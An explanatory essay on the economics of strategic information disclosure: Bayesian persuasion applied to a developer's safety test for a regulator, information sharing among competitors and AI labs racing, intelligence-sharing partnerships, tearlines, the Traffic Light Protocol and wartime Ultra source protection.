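Suppose a developer needs a regulator's approval for a system. Neither knows whether the system is safe, and both put the chance at 0.3. The regulator will approve the system if it puts that chance at 0.5 or higher. The developer wants approval whether or not the system is safe, so its assurance alone gives the regulator no reason to change its estimate. But the developer may design the test, the regulator can see the design, and the developer must report whatever the test shows.

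Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, solved this problem with the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses an investigation and a judge who must convict or acquit. With no test, the developer never wins approval. With a perfect test, it wins 30% of the time. Its best test passes every safe system and also passes three out of seven unsafe ones:

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

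The system passes 60% of the time, and a pass raises the regulator's belief that it is safe to exactly 0.5, which is just enough for approval. The regulator knows that the developer chose the test to win approval, and that half the systems that pass such a test are unsafe. But a pass is still real evidence, and it makes approving as good a choice as refusing. The regulator could still refuse, but the developer could make approval the better choice by using a test that fails slightly more of the unsafe systems. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff typically does not depend on how the recipient breaks such ties.

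Only the developer benefits from the test. If the regulator refused every system, it would be right 70% of the time. If it follows the test, it correctly approves the 30% of systems that are safe and correctly refuses another 40% that are unsafe, so it is still right 70% of the time.

The developer's chance of approval is 0.3 divided by the belief that the regulator requires. If the regulator approved at 0.4, its interests would be closer to the developer's, and the developer would choose a weaker test that the system passed 75% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that closer interests can reduce the information that the sender provides, in contrast to earlier work on strategic communication. If the regulator could bind itself to require 0.9, the developer would choose a test that the system passed only a third of the time, and the regulator would be right in about 97% of cases. The regulator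 would gain even more by choosing the test itself, if it knew enough to design one.

### If the developer does not report what the test shows

The 60% depends on the developer's commitment to report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a drug trial before they enrol patients. The 60% still holds if the developer is free to hide the result, as long as it cannot fake one and the regulator knows which test it chose. By the unravelling argument, the regulator then treats silence as a failure.

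Faking does more damage. Suppose the developer can sometimes replace the result with a false pass, and the regulator cannot tell when. Under a formula in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), the developer can still win approval 60% of the time if the chance of an honest report is at least 4/7, or about 57%. It does so by designing a stricter test to offset the possible false passes. If the chance of an honest report is 80%, for example, the test itself would pass only two of every seven unsafe systems. Below 4/7, even a perfect test would not make a reported pass convincing, so the chance of approval falls from 60% to zero.

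A recipient can gain when it trusts the sender somewhat less. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who wants a firm to invest and orders a report on the economy from the central bank. If the bank is certain to report honestly, the leader orders a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank withstands pressure only two-thirds of the time, the leader has to order a fully revealing report to persuade the firm, whose expected profit rises to 1/3. If credibility falls any further, the leader cannot obtain large investments and does best to provide no information.

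The developer might also run more tests in secret and show only the good results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) finds that this need not matter when the regulator can only approve or refuse. If the system passes, the developer already has approval, and if it fails the best test, it is certainly unsafe.

The problem appears when the developer could gain more from another test. Suppose the regulator allows a limited release if it puts the probability that the system is safe above 1/3, and a full release if it puts it above 2/3. After a public test raises that probability to 1/2, the developer could secretly run a conclusive test, then publish a good result to win full release or hide a bad one to keep the limited release. A regulator that expects this will doubt the developer whenever no second result appears. Dai and colleagues show that the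 developer can then lose part of what it would gain from full commitment, if the regulator is unsure enough about how many extra tests the developer can run. If the regulator knows the maximum, the developer can run that many and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

Registration rules reduce this doubt only if people obey them. Dai and colleagues cite a count by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of clinical trials that had to submit results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

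### How people behave in experiments

Experiments support Crawford and Sobel's central prediction that senders convey more when their interests are closer to the recipient's. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Dickhaut and colleagues ran the first test in 1995 and found this pattern. But senders often tell more than the theory predicts, as Cai and Wang (2006) found when they varied how far the two parties' interests differed. Recipients in their experiment also trusted the messages too much. Forsythe and colleagues (1999) set up a market in which theory predicted no trade and no benefit from talk, but talk increased trade, partly because recipients were too credulous.

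Fréchette and colleagues studied both cheap talk (claims that cannot be checked) and tests designed by the sender in one experiment, with 384 students at New York University who each played 25 rounds. The computer drew a ball from an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. The recipient earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The sender first announced a plan for which messages to send for each colour. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan, but the change took effect only some of the time. In some sessions senders could lie about the colour, and in others they could withhold it but not lie.

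The table shows the predicted correlation between the ball's colour and a rational recipient's guess. At 0 the messages convey nothing, and at 1 they reveal the colour.

| Chance that the announced plan applies | Rule | Predicted correlation | What senders conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Can lie | 0 | More than predicted |
| 20% | Can only withhold | 1 | Less than predicted |
| 100% | Can lie | 0.5 | Less than predicted |
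| 100% | Can only withhold | 0.5 | More than predicted |

The first row is close to pure cheap talk. An aversion to lying could explain the extra honesty in that row, but it can't explain why senders conveyed too little when their plan was binding and they could lie. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the pattern to a group of senders who ignored the value of a binding plan and acted as though they had made no commitment. When the plan was fully binding, whether senders could lie should have made no difference, but they conveyed more when they could only withhold information. Fréchette and colleagues see this gap as a new argument for making false reports harder.

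## Exchange between competitors, once and over time

Even if rivals believe one another's warnings, they may prefer not to exchange them. Economists have studied this choice mostly for market information, such as demand forecasts and cost figures. In their models, unlike in the unravelling argument, a firm decides whether to share before it learns anything, for instance by joining a trade association that collects members' figures, so staying out reveals nothing about what the firm later finds. Most of the models also assume that firms report truthfully if they share.

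### Market information

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. Production is free, and the price is *a* minus their total output, where *a* is equally likely to be 9 or 15. Only firm 1 will learn which. If it shares the figure, it earns 9 in the weak market and 25 in the strong one, or 17 on average. If it keeps quiet, firm 2 makes 4 units in either case, and firm 1 earns 6.25 or 30.25, or 18.25 on average. Firm 1 earns more on average by keeping quiet because sharing would lead firm 2 to make more in the strong market, when each sale is worth most.

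Now suppose that *a* is always 12, firm 2's cost is 3 per unit, and firm 1's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Firm 1 earns 13 on average by sharing its cost and 11.25 by concealing it. When firm 2 learns that firm 1's cost is low, it cuts its output and leaves firm 1 more of the market. When it learns that the cost is high, it raises its output, but firm 1 loses little profit because it is selling so little.

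If firms set prices instead, both results reverse. A firm that sees strong demand wants its rival to see it too, since the rival will then charge more. A firm with low costs would rather hide them, because its rival would respond by lowering its price when the firm had the most sales to lose.

| What the information concerns | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, which affects everyone | Conceal | Share |
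| Each firm's own costs | Share | Conceal |

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, established the results in the table's top row for two firms whose products are substitutes, and found that they reverse when the products are complements. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that firms choosing quantities conceal what they know about demand, no matter how closely their forecasts agree. Her *Information Transmission* (1986) added the results for private costs. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, derived all the results in the left-hand column for markets with more than two firms.

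In *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly* (1993, published 1996), Raith brought nearly all of these models into one framework. He thought the result in the bottom right-hand cell, that firms setting prices do best to conceal their costs, would not extend beyond two firms. Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, traced this conclusion to an error and showed that the result holds for any number of firms.

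Firms can more easily sustain an exchange in which each receives information only if it gives some. Currarini and Feri's survey *Information sharing in oligopoly* measures the similarity of firms' products on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When *n* firms choose quantities and the information concerns demand, an agreement to pool everything raises their profits if similarity is below 2/(*n* + 1). The limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.33 for five, so pooling that is profitable for two rivals may not be profitable for a whole industry.

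Smaller groups can survive where such a pool would be unprofitable. If the firms' forecasts tend to err in the same direction, two firms that share theirs also learn something about what the others expect, without telling the others anything. In one of Currarini and Feri's examples, with four firms selling identical products, three exchange forecasts and do not want to admit the fourth, because they can already guess most of what it knows.

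A flaw in a component that every laboratory uses resembles the demand figure, and a weakness in one laboratory's own system resembles a private cost. But the firms in these models use information only to decide how much to make or charge. A safety warning can also prevent an accident, and that benefit may easily exceed the effects described above. In the first example, keeping quiet raises firm 1's profit by only 7%. Currarini and Feri also report that there is little evidence from real markets, partly because competitors who share such information may be breaking antitrust law and rarely leave data.

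### Security information and a firm's own spending

Models of security information sharing include the benefit of preventing harm, but they differ on how a firm responds to a warning. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) compares two of the best-known models. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) treated a partner's information as a substitute for a firm's own security spending, while Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) allowed sharing and spending to reinforce each other.

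Suppose a firm with *x* units of protection expects to lose 100/(1 + *x*) to attacks, and each unit costs 1. To minimize its total cost, the firm buys 9 units and expects to lose 10. If a partner's reports provide the equivalent of 3 units free, the firm substitutes them for its own protection and buys only 6. It saves 3 but is no safer than before, so a partner that shared the reports to reduce its own risk gains nothing from them.

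In Gordon and colleagues' model, a law that makes firms share information reduces their spending on security but can still leave society better off. Firms don't share voluntarily, so they need a further incentive. One possibility is to charge each member of a sharing group for the other members' losses, which in effect raises the alignment weight.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms can gain customers by sharing, because people trust a firm they believe takes security seriously. If this effect is strong enough, when one firm shares more or spends more on security, the other has a reason to do the same. Shared reports may also encourage spending by helping firms see what is worth buying. Naghizadeh and Liu cite an argument by Gordon and colleagues (2015) that firms put off security investments when they are unsure of the benefit, and that information from others reduces this uncertainty.

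The right model depends on what the report contains. A list of addresses that attacks are coming from can replace a firm's own investigation, while a report that a certain defence stopped an attack gives a firm more reason to buy that defence. The customer effect occurs only if customers notice that a firm shares and approve of it. Investors seem to respond less favourably. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies of share prices, both of which found that firms lost market value after announcing a breach.

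### Shared knowledge in a race

When firms compete to be first with a dangerous technology, sharing can change how much risk they take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, where several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and equals 1 when a team cares only about its own victory.

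Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

In the first column, when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, because a higher level would lose it too many races and a lower one would make winning too dangerous. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose and would give up all safety to get ahead. To stay in front, the leader must then limit its safety level to the size of its lead, which averages one third.

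In the second column, teams are safest when they know neither capability, but teams that know both are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader who can see that it is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. So whether publishing capability results is dangerous depends on what the teams already know and how much they mind losing.

Sharing the capability itself is worse in this model. With *e* = 1, a leader whose lead is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it gives away knowledge that reduces its lead to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. Sharing safety knowledge has the opposite effect. If both teams learn a method that halves the delay that safety causes, a leader whose lead is still 0.4 can double its safety level to 0.8.

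That last result depends on the assumption that capability is fixed. Trager, Emery-Xu, Stafford and colleagues dropped this assumption in their work on the trade-off between safety and performance. When safety becomes easier to achieve, their developers can respond by building more powerful systems, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and this can raise the total risk. To predict the effect of sharing a safety method, one would need to know how much of the benefit developers would use to increase performance, which probably differs between methods.

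In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager also considered a leader that offers to share its technology with a state that is behind, in exchange for that state's agreement to leave the race. They had in mind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can receive help with civilian nuclear power. The offer makes sense only if the leader would notice the other state using the shared knowledge to rejoin the race.

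This all assumes that being first is valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that it may not be, since later companies can copy the leader's research and face clearer rules. They add that AI development may have no end point. In that case the same companies will keep dealing with one another, and each can make its help depend on what the others did before.

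### When later warnings repay earlier ones

Suppose two parties can each send the other one warning per round. A warning is worth *v* to the party that receives it and costs *c* to the party that gives it, so each gains *v* − *c* per round when both share. A party that withholds its warning saves *c*. Its partner notices with probability *d* and then stops sharing for good. The weight on the future, *δ*, is what a gain of 1 in the next round is worth now, and it is lower if the relationship may soon end. Sharing is worthwhile for both as long as the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

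$$c \le \frac{d\,\delta\,(v-c)}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{c}{c + d(v-c)}.$$

With *v* = 5 and *c* = 2, the parties need a *δ* of at least 0.4 if withholding is always noticed, and about 0.77 if it is noticed only one time in five. If they discount the future only because the relationship might end, they can tolerate up to a 60% chance that it ends after each round in the first case and about 23% in the second.

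The lower detection rate is more realistic for safety information, since rivals seldom know what a laboratory has found unless it tells them. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest some signs that a firm has withheld information, such as an outsider discovering a breach the firm never reported. They assume these signs reveal concealment more than half the time, which seems optimistic for a laboratory's unpublished test results.

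Honest parties can also come under suspicion. Suppose a party that shared everything still looks guilty with probability *f*. The required *δ* becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{c}{c(1-f) + (d-f)(v-c)}.$$

| Chance of noticing that a partner withheld | Required *δ* with no false suspicion | Required *δ* when *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.95 |

In the last row, a false-suspicion rate of 12% or more makes this arrangement impossible at any *δ* below 1. Even at 10%, two honest partners would break off after ten rounds on average.

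Permanently ending the exchange is therefore a poor response to weak evidence. Naghizadeh and Liu construct a better one for two firms whose conduct an outside monitor rates after each round. If the monitor suspects one firm and clears the other, the suspect gives up some of its future gains to the cleared firm, for example by sharing for a while without getting anything back. If the monitor suspects both or neither, nothing changes. When the firms count equally, the transfer needed to remove any gain from withholding is *c*/(*d* − *f*). With *c* = 2, *d* = 80% and *f* = 10%, that is about 2.9. It rises to 4.4 if the monitor catches only 55% of concealment. Because the other firm receives everything the suspect gives up, a mistaken rating doesn't reduce their combined gains.

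Naghizadeh and Liu prove that such a monitor, which could be a government body or a research group, lets sufficiently patient firms come close to full sharing. The result still holds without a monitor if the firms report their suspicions of one another on a common platform. The proof also covers larger groups, but full sharing isn't always the best aim for them. When several firms report the same attack, the others learn less from each further report, and the last firm to disclose may lose more than everyone else gains.

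#### Limits on what repetition can do

The condition applies to each party separately, and partners are seldom equal. If the first party's warnings are worth only 2.2 to the second, and the second still loses 2 for each warning it gives, the second needs a *δ* of at least 0.91 even with perfect detection. If the first party's warnings are worth less than 2 to it, the second will not take part unless it receives something else.

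Repetition also adds little when the parties would share much anyway. Suppose the two laboratories in the earlier example take turns finding flaws of the same kind in each other's systems. Each gains 11.5 per round from exchanging full reports and 11 from exchanging sanitised ones, which they would send without any agreement. A laboratory that sends a sanitised report when it owes a full one saves 4.5 once, and if the other then switches to sanitised reports too, it loses only 0.5 in each later round. They would need a *δ* of at least 0.9 to keep exchanging full reports, even if each always noticed what the other had cut.

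Sharing is also hard to sustain when both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to share in that round, so neither loses anything by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A laboratory that expects to win a race outright next year is close to this position. *Strategic Information Exchange* describes an exchange with no fixed end. The players first report what they know about their own situations, which lets each work out how much the other gives up by sending information. Each then releases its own information at a rate that rewards the other's effort. If the players are patient enough, they can reach any feasible outcome that leaves neither worse off than acting on what it knew at the start.

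#### Conversations that need both sides

Jeremy Stein's *Conversations among Competitors* (2008) describes a reason for rivals to share that doesn't depend on punishment. In its model, two rivals take turns developing a line of thought, and neither can think of the next idea without hearing the last one. A player who withholds an idea can still use it but ends the conversation.

A simple version shows the trade-off. Each idea is worth 1 to a player who has it and costs that player *θ* if the rival has it as well or instead. A player who has just heard an idea thinks of the next with probability *p*. The value of passing an idea on, compared with keeping quiet, is then

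$$\frac{p-\theta}{1-p},$$

so honest conversation continues as long as *p* is greater than *θ*. If the rival's use of an idea costs a player 0.3 and the chance of a useful reply is 50%, sharing is worth 0.4. If the chance of a reply is 20%, the player keeps quiet.

Stein used the model to explain why valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups while less developed ones spread widely. Engineers from two laboratories who are puzzling over the same strange failure may be in the situation he modeled, since neither can get much further alone. A laboratory that has already found the cause and the remedy does not need a reply, so a finished safety finding may be harder to get from a rival than a half-understood one.

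### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

Sometimes a party would gladly reveal one fact but cannot do so without exposing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could settle the question, but they would also find country 2's weak point, which country 1 could then attack.

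Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 would win 70% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. If country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely, it offers only 0.2 of the territory. A weak country 2 accepts. A strong one expects 0.6 from fighting, so it goes to war, and country 1 then expects only 0.2. Both would have done better if country 1 had kept 0.3 of the territory and given country 2 the other 0.7. But country 2 will not admit the inspectors if it would lose more from an attack on its weak point than the 0.1 it stands to gain from that split.

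DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that commits the player's conduct in advance. Each device first reads the other players' devices. If they are all the ones the players agreed on, it reveals its owner's private information and carries out the agreed action. If a player has used a different device, it reveals nothing to that player and joins the others in punishing them. Here, country 1's device would bind the country to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and never to attack the weak point. Country 2's device would admit the inspectors only after reading that commitment.

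With such devices, the players can achieve in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure against punishment by the rest. These include every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could gain without someone else losing. The earlier *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a similar result only for two players without private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) added private information, but its players could not prove what they knew. They could therefore reach only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying, and in some bargaining problems no efficient outcome meets that condition.

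The result is that efficient outcomes are possible, though there are usually inefficient equilibria too. It requires that players can prove their information, can read one another's commitments and can't break their own. DiGiovanni and Clifton had in mind computer programs that can read each other's source code, and they say that current systems lack these abilities. A government can't show a rival its future decisions in this way. It can sign an agreement before revealing the information, but the recipient may still break the agreement once it knows the secret.

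### Intelligence partnerships

Intelligence services exchange secrets for years with no court to enforce their bargains, so their partnerships are a good test of these ideas. In the interview archived by the LSE, James Walsh says states share when they trust each other to guard secrets and report accurately, and that common interests foster this trust. He gives the United States and Britain as an example.

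Walsh found that the United States often relied on hierarchy when trust was missing. Early in the Cold War, American officials feared that West Germany might make a deal with the Soviet Union and that Soviet agents had penetrated the West German government, but the country's intelligence was potentially valuable. The United States paid for most of West Germany's intelligence work and placed its own staff inside the service, where they could watch what it did. It could also threaten to withdraw its support. Walsh found similar arrangements with South Vietnam in the 1960s and later with countries in the Middle East.

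Both parts of the arrangement fit the repeated-exchange condition. With *v* = 5, *c* = 2 and a 20% chance that withholding is noticed, the partner needs a *δ* of at least 0.77 to keep sharing. If the stronger state also provides support worth 3 per round and would withdraw it on noticing that the partner had withheld something, the threshold falls to 0.63. If the stronger state also has staff inside the partner's service who raise the chance of detection to 80%, the threshold falls to 0.29. Even a partner that cares little about the relationship would then have reason to share.

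The stronger state does not always keep its advantage. According to Walsh, the United States needed human sources so badly after the attacks of September 2001 that countries with access to them could demand arms sales, economic support or silence about human rights abuses. In the model, *v* had risen only for the United States, and the other countries demanded more in return.

Three restrictions reported in 2025 are less clear tests of the theory. In March, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky at the White House. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause in a television interview. In a joint statement on 11 March, Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire and the United States said it would lift the pause immediately. Neither government said Ukraine had withheld any intelligence.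 The United States used its intelligence as leverage over the war, as the stronger partner can in one of Walsh's hierarchies.

In October, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States and sometimes withheld information. They mentioned concerns about human rights and the politicisation of intelligence. This is better evidence than most because the people who made the decisions described them on the record, although they did not say what they had withheld.

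The British case is less certain. CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, because it considered American strikes on the boats illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. The British government declined to comment on intelligence matters, and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false.

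If CNN was right, Britain and the Netherlands were reacting to what the recipient might do with the information. The repeated-exchange condition leaves this out because it treats *c* as fixed, but *c* rises if the recipient uses a report in a way the sender thinks unlawful or passes it to someone else. Walsh recalls that President Trump gave Russian officials intelligence from Israel, and he expected this to make other countries more reluctant to share. A sender can respond by withholding one kind of report and continuing to share the rest. The Dutch services described such decisions, and the British restriction, as CNN reported it, covered only one subject.

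These cases became public because officials disclosed them or someone leaked them. When a service quietly leaves something out of a report, its partner may never find out, and neither will anyone studying the partnership. The public record therefore can't show how often partners withhold information or what value of *d* they face.

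## Removing the source from a report and limiting where it travels

A service that shares a report can protect its source by sanitising the text and by limiting who can read it and how they can use it. American agencies have published many of their rules for doing both, so readers can follow a report from the agent who supplied it to the people who must act on it.

### One report, from collection to release

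Suppose an American agency has an agent inside a violent group. On 3 May the agent attends a four-person meeting where the group's leader says they will attack a certain electricity substation with drones in the week of 10 June. The agency sends a classified report to a short list of readers that doesn't include the power company or the local police.

To reach them, the agency writes a tearline, a releasable summary traditionally placed below the classified text so that the reader could tear it off. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, set the current rules in September 2012. *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires a tearline to give the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The tearline must also be consistent with the full report, so the agency can leave things out but can't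 contradict what it knows. In this case the agency might make the following changes.

| Full report | Tearline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent heard the plan from the leader | A potentially credible source reported the plan | The original shows how close the agent is to the leader |
| Four people met on 3 May | No mention | The leader would have only three suspects |
| The attack will take place in the week of 10 June | The attack will take place in June | Few people know the week |
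| The target is a named substation | Unchanged | The company must know what to guard |
| The group will use drones | Unchanged | The company must know what to guard against |

The agency may also merge the report with other material. If the police already know that the group has bought drones, a summary that combines the report with what they know could have come from either source. The agency can also delay the report. If the leader briefs twenty more members on 20 May, a report issued after that date could have come from any of 23 people.

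An exact quotation may also show which conversation or document the agency obtained. An older directive released by the CIA required officers to extract or paraphrase intelligence before giving it to foreigners, so that nobody could deduce where it came from.

The agency that collected the information, called the originator, approves the final text of the tearline. Others can request a tearline and suggest wording. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, and must give a reason if it refuses. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency, and agency heads can take a dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. If several agencies have sensitive sources involved, the National Counterterrorism Center can call them together to agree on the wording. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI then send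 the tearline to local police and emergency services.

The company now knows what to protect and from what threat, but it has to guard the substation for 30 days instead of 7. It also can't judge the source for itself. When a threat report has not yet been evaluated, the tearline describes the source's credibility as either "undetermined" or "potentially credible", and the second label could cover anyone from a trusted agent to a plausible stranger. ODNI's directive requires agencies to add whatever context they safely can and to tell recipients if the agency's opinion of the source changes. Without that context, a recipient may believe a fabricator, as American analysts believed the Iraqi informant known as Curveball.

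### Originator control and the third-party rule

The few people who receive the full report also face restrictions. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, they may share a report marked for originator control within their own organisation, and in some cases with headquarters and senior officials, without asking. They need permission to send it further or to take investigative, operational or legal action based on it. Such action could expose the source, because if the FBI arrested the group's leader on 4 May, he would know that one of three people had talked.

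An analyst who puts one originator-controlled sentence into a long assessment may send the assessment only to people already authorised to read that sentence, unless the originator agrees otherwise. ODNI therefore tells agencies to use the originator-control marking only where other protections would fall short, and most threat reports that carry it must come with a tearline. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, an originator that wants control must mark the document to say so. Agencies may pass on classified intelligence created since 28 June 2010 without this marking under the ordinary rules.

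Between countries, the same principle is called the third-party rule. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report on how countries oversee their agencies, describes it as the dominant principle of international cooperation. American agencies apply it by marking a document with the countries that may receive it. Under ODNI's *ICPG 710.2/403.5*, nobody may release the document to any other country without the originator's consent.

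The German Federal Constitutional Court (2016) explained the rule in a dispute over search terms. The American National Security Agency had given Germany's foreign intelligence service lists of terms to search for in the communications the service collected, and a parliamentary committee investigating surveillance asked to see the lists. The German government asked for American consent, did not get it, and refused to hand them over.

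The court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that the state that supplies intelligence keeps control of it after the transfer and decides who counts as a third party. The United States counted the German parliament as one. The rule allows disclosure if the supplier consents, and the recipient must make reasonable efforts to obtain that consent. The court also observed that services follow the rule without legal compulsion because each wants its own secrets protected and wants others to find it reliable. This is an example of the repeated exchange described in the previous section.

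The third-party rule protects sources partly by limiting oversight, because a service can't show its own parliament material that belongs to someone else. In 2020, the German Federal Constitutional Court took a firmer position on this than it had four years earlier. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) requires that independent bodies be able to oversee the foreign service's surveillance without being obstructed by the third-party rule.

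International organisations can restrict themselves in a similar way. The UN traditionally refused to give its members information about one another. Boatner pointed out that this made it almost impossible for the UN to tell its own field missions about arms flows or financial support for the fighting.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Firms that exchange security warnings have no shared classification system, so many use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. According to the *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, incident response teams had used the protocol for nearly two decades, although its first formal version dates from 2016. FIRST, an international forum of those teams, issued the current version, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

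| Label | Who may read the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as those present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

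Anyone who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows has to ask the source. The AMBER label allows sharing with clients because they may need the warning to protect themselves.

The labels limit who may read a report but don't change its text, so a TLP:RED report may still name the firm that wrote it. The Chatham House Rule, which governs many private meetings, lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who was there. A firm that fears for its reputation would care more about this rule, while a firm that fears attackers will read its report needs a restrictive label. Participants can apply both at once.

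A firm that gives information to a government can't rely on the label alone, because FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom of information laws. In October 2024 the White House tried to reassure firms by committing federal agencies to follow the labels on cybersecurity information that others share voluntarily (*Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol*, 2024). The commitment applies only where it does not conflict with existing law or policy, according to *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024) by ONCD, the White House's cyber office. ONCD also admitted that the government had to be clearer about how it handled such information.

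### Showing a different source

A sender can sometimes release a fact in full by finding another source for it. Suppose a government learns from an intercepted phone call that a neighbouring state is building a missile base. The government can buy a commercial satellite image of the site and publish that instead. Anyone can check the image, and it doesn't reveal that the call was intercepted.

The choice of site may still reveal something. If the base looks like one warehouse among thousands, the neighbour will wonder why anyone photographed it. The government can reduce this risk by buying images of the whole region every month. Boatner recommended that international organisations similarly ask every member regularly for the same basic facts about its ports, roads and airports. Asking only after a crisis has begun is harder, because ordinary facts may have become sensitive by then.

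Britain had to solve this problem on a huge scale in the Second World War. Ultra was the name for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine, which codebreakers at Bletchley Park read from 1940 onwards. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), a talk by a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, describes strict rules about who could know of Ultra and how they could use it. These rules took time to develop. An earlier lecture with the same title (Hinsley, 1992) explains that Britain read many German messages during the fighting in Norway and France in 1940 but could make no practical use of them because it lacked secure ways to handle them.

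Officers who passed on information from an intercept had to attribute it to another source. A wartime instruction on messages intercepted in the field, released by the NSA, banned the phrase "reliable source" because the enemy had learned what it meant. In one of its examples, an intercept shows that an enemy unit has postponed an attack by two hours, and a commander wants to warn nearby troops. The suggested warning is that reconnaissance has found a considerable concentration of the enemy.

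Falsely crediting intelligence to an aircraft fails if the enemy knows that no aircraft flew that day. Arranging a real second source is safer. If a decrypt gives the position of a convoy, a commander can send an aircraft over it and attack only after the ships' crews have had time to report the aircraft. The enemy then has a true but incomplete explanation for the attack. The flight takes time, and on a cloudy day the commander may have to let the convoy go.

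Bayes' rule shows why the second source is worth the effort. Suppose German investigators put the chance that the Allies were reading a cipher at 1%, and a surprising attack on a convoy was five times as likely if they were. One such attack would raise the estimate to about 5%, and three independent ones would raise it to 56%. If a visible aircraft helped explain each attack, so that the attack was only 1.2 times as likely if the Allies were reading the cipher, three attacks would raise the estimate to 1.7%.

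In October 1942, attacks guided partly by Ultra sank 45% of the cargo shipped to Rommel's army in North Africa. The Italians sometimes warned that Allied behaviour suggested someone was reading German ciphers, and the Germans held several inquiries but kept trusting their cipher machines. Hinsley thought the British precautions worked and were justified, since any confirmation that the ciphers were being read would have led the Germans to make them safe. He also stressed that the Germans had not imagined machines as advanced as those at Bletchley. An enemy with less confidence in its ciphers might have seen through the same cover, so it is hard to say how much of the secrecy was due to British care.

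Avoiding an enemy leaves less evidence than attacking one. Hinsley cited an estimate that routing convoys around German submarines saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941, and the submarine crews would have noticed only that no ships appeared.

### How readers work out the source anyway

Suppose six firms belong to a forum where members warn one another about security flaws, and a warning arrives from "an unnamed member". An outsider with no other information would put the chance that any given firm sent it at one in six. If the warning mentions a feature that only two firms have, the chance rises to one in two for each of them.

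The other members know more than the outsider. Each knows that it did not send the warning, so it starts with a one-in-five chance of guessing the sender. If it is one of the two firms with the feature, it knows that the other one sent the warning. The member best placed to identify the sender is therefore the one with the most similar product, which may also be the sender's closest rival.

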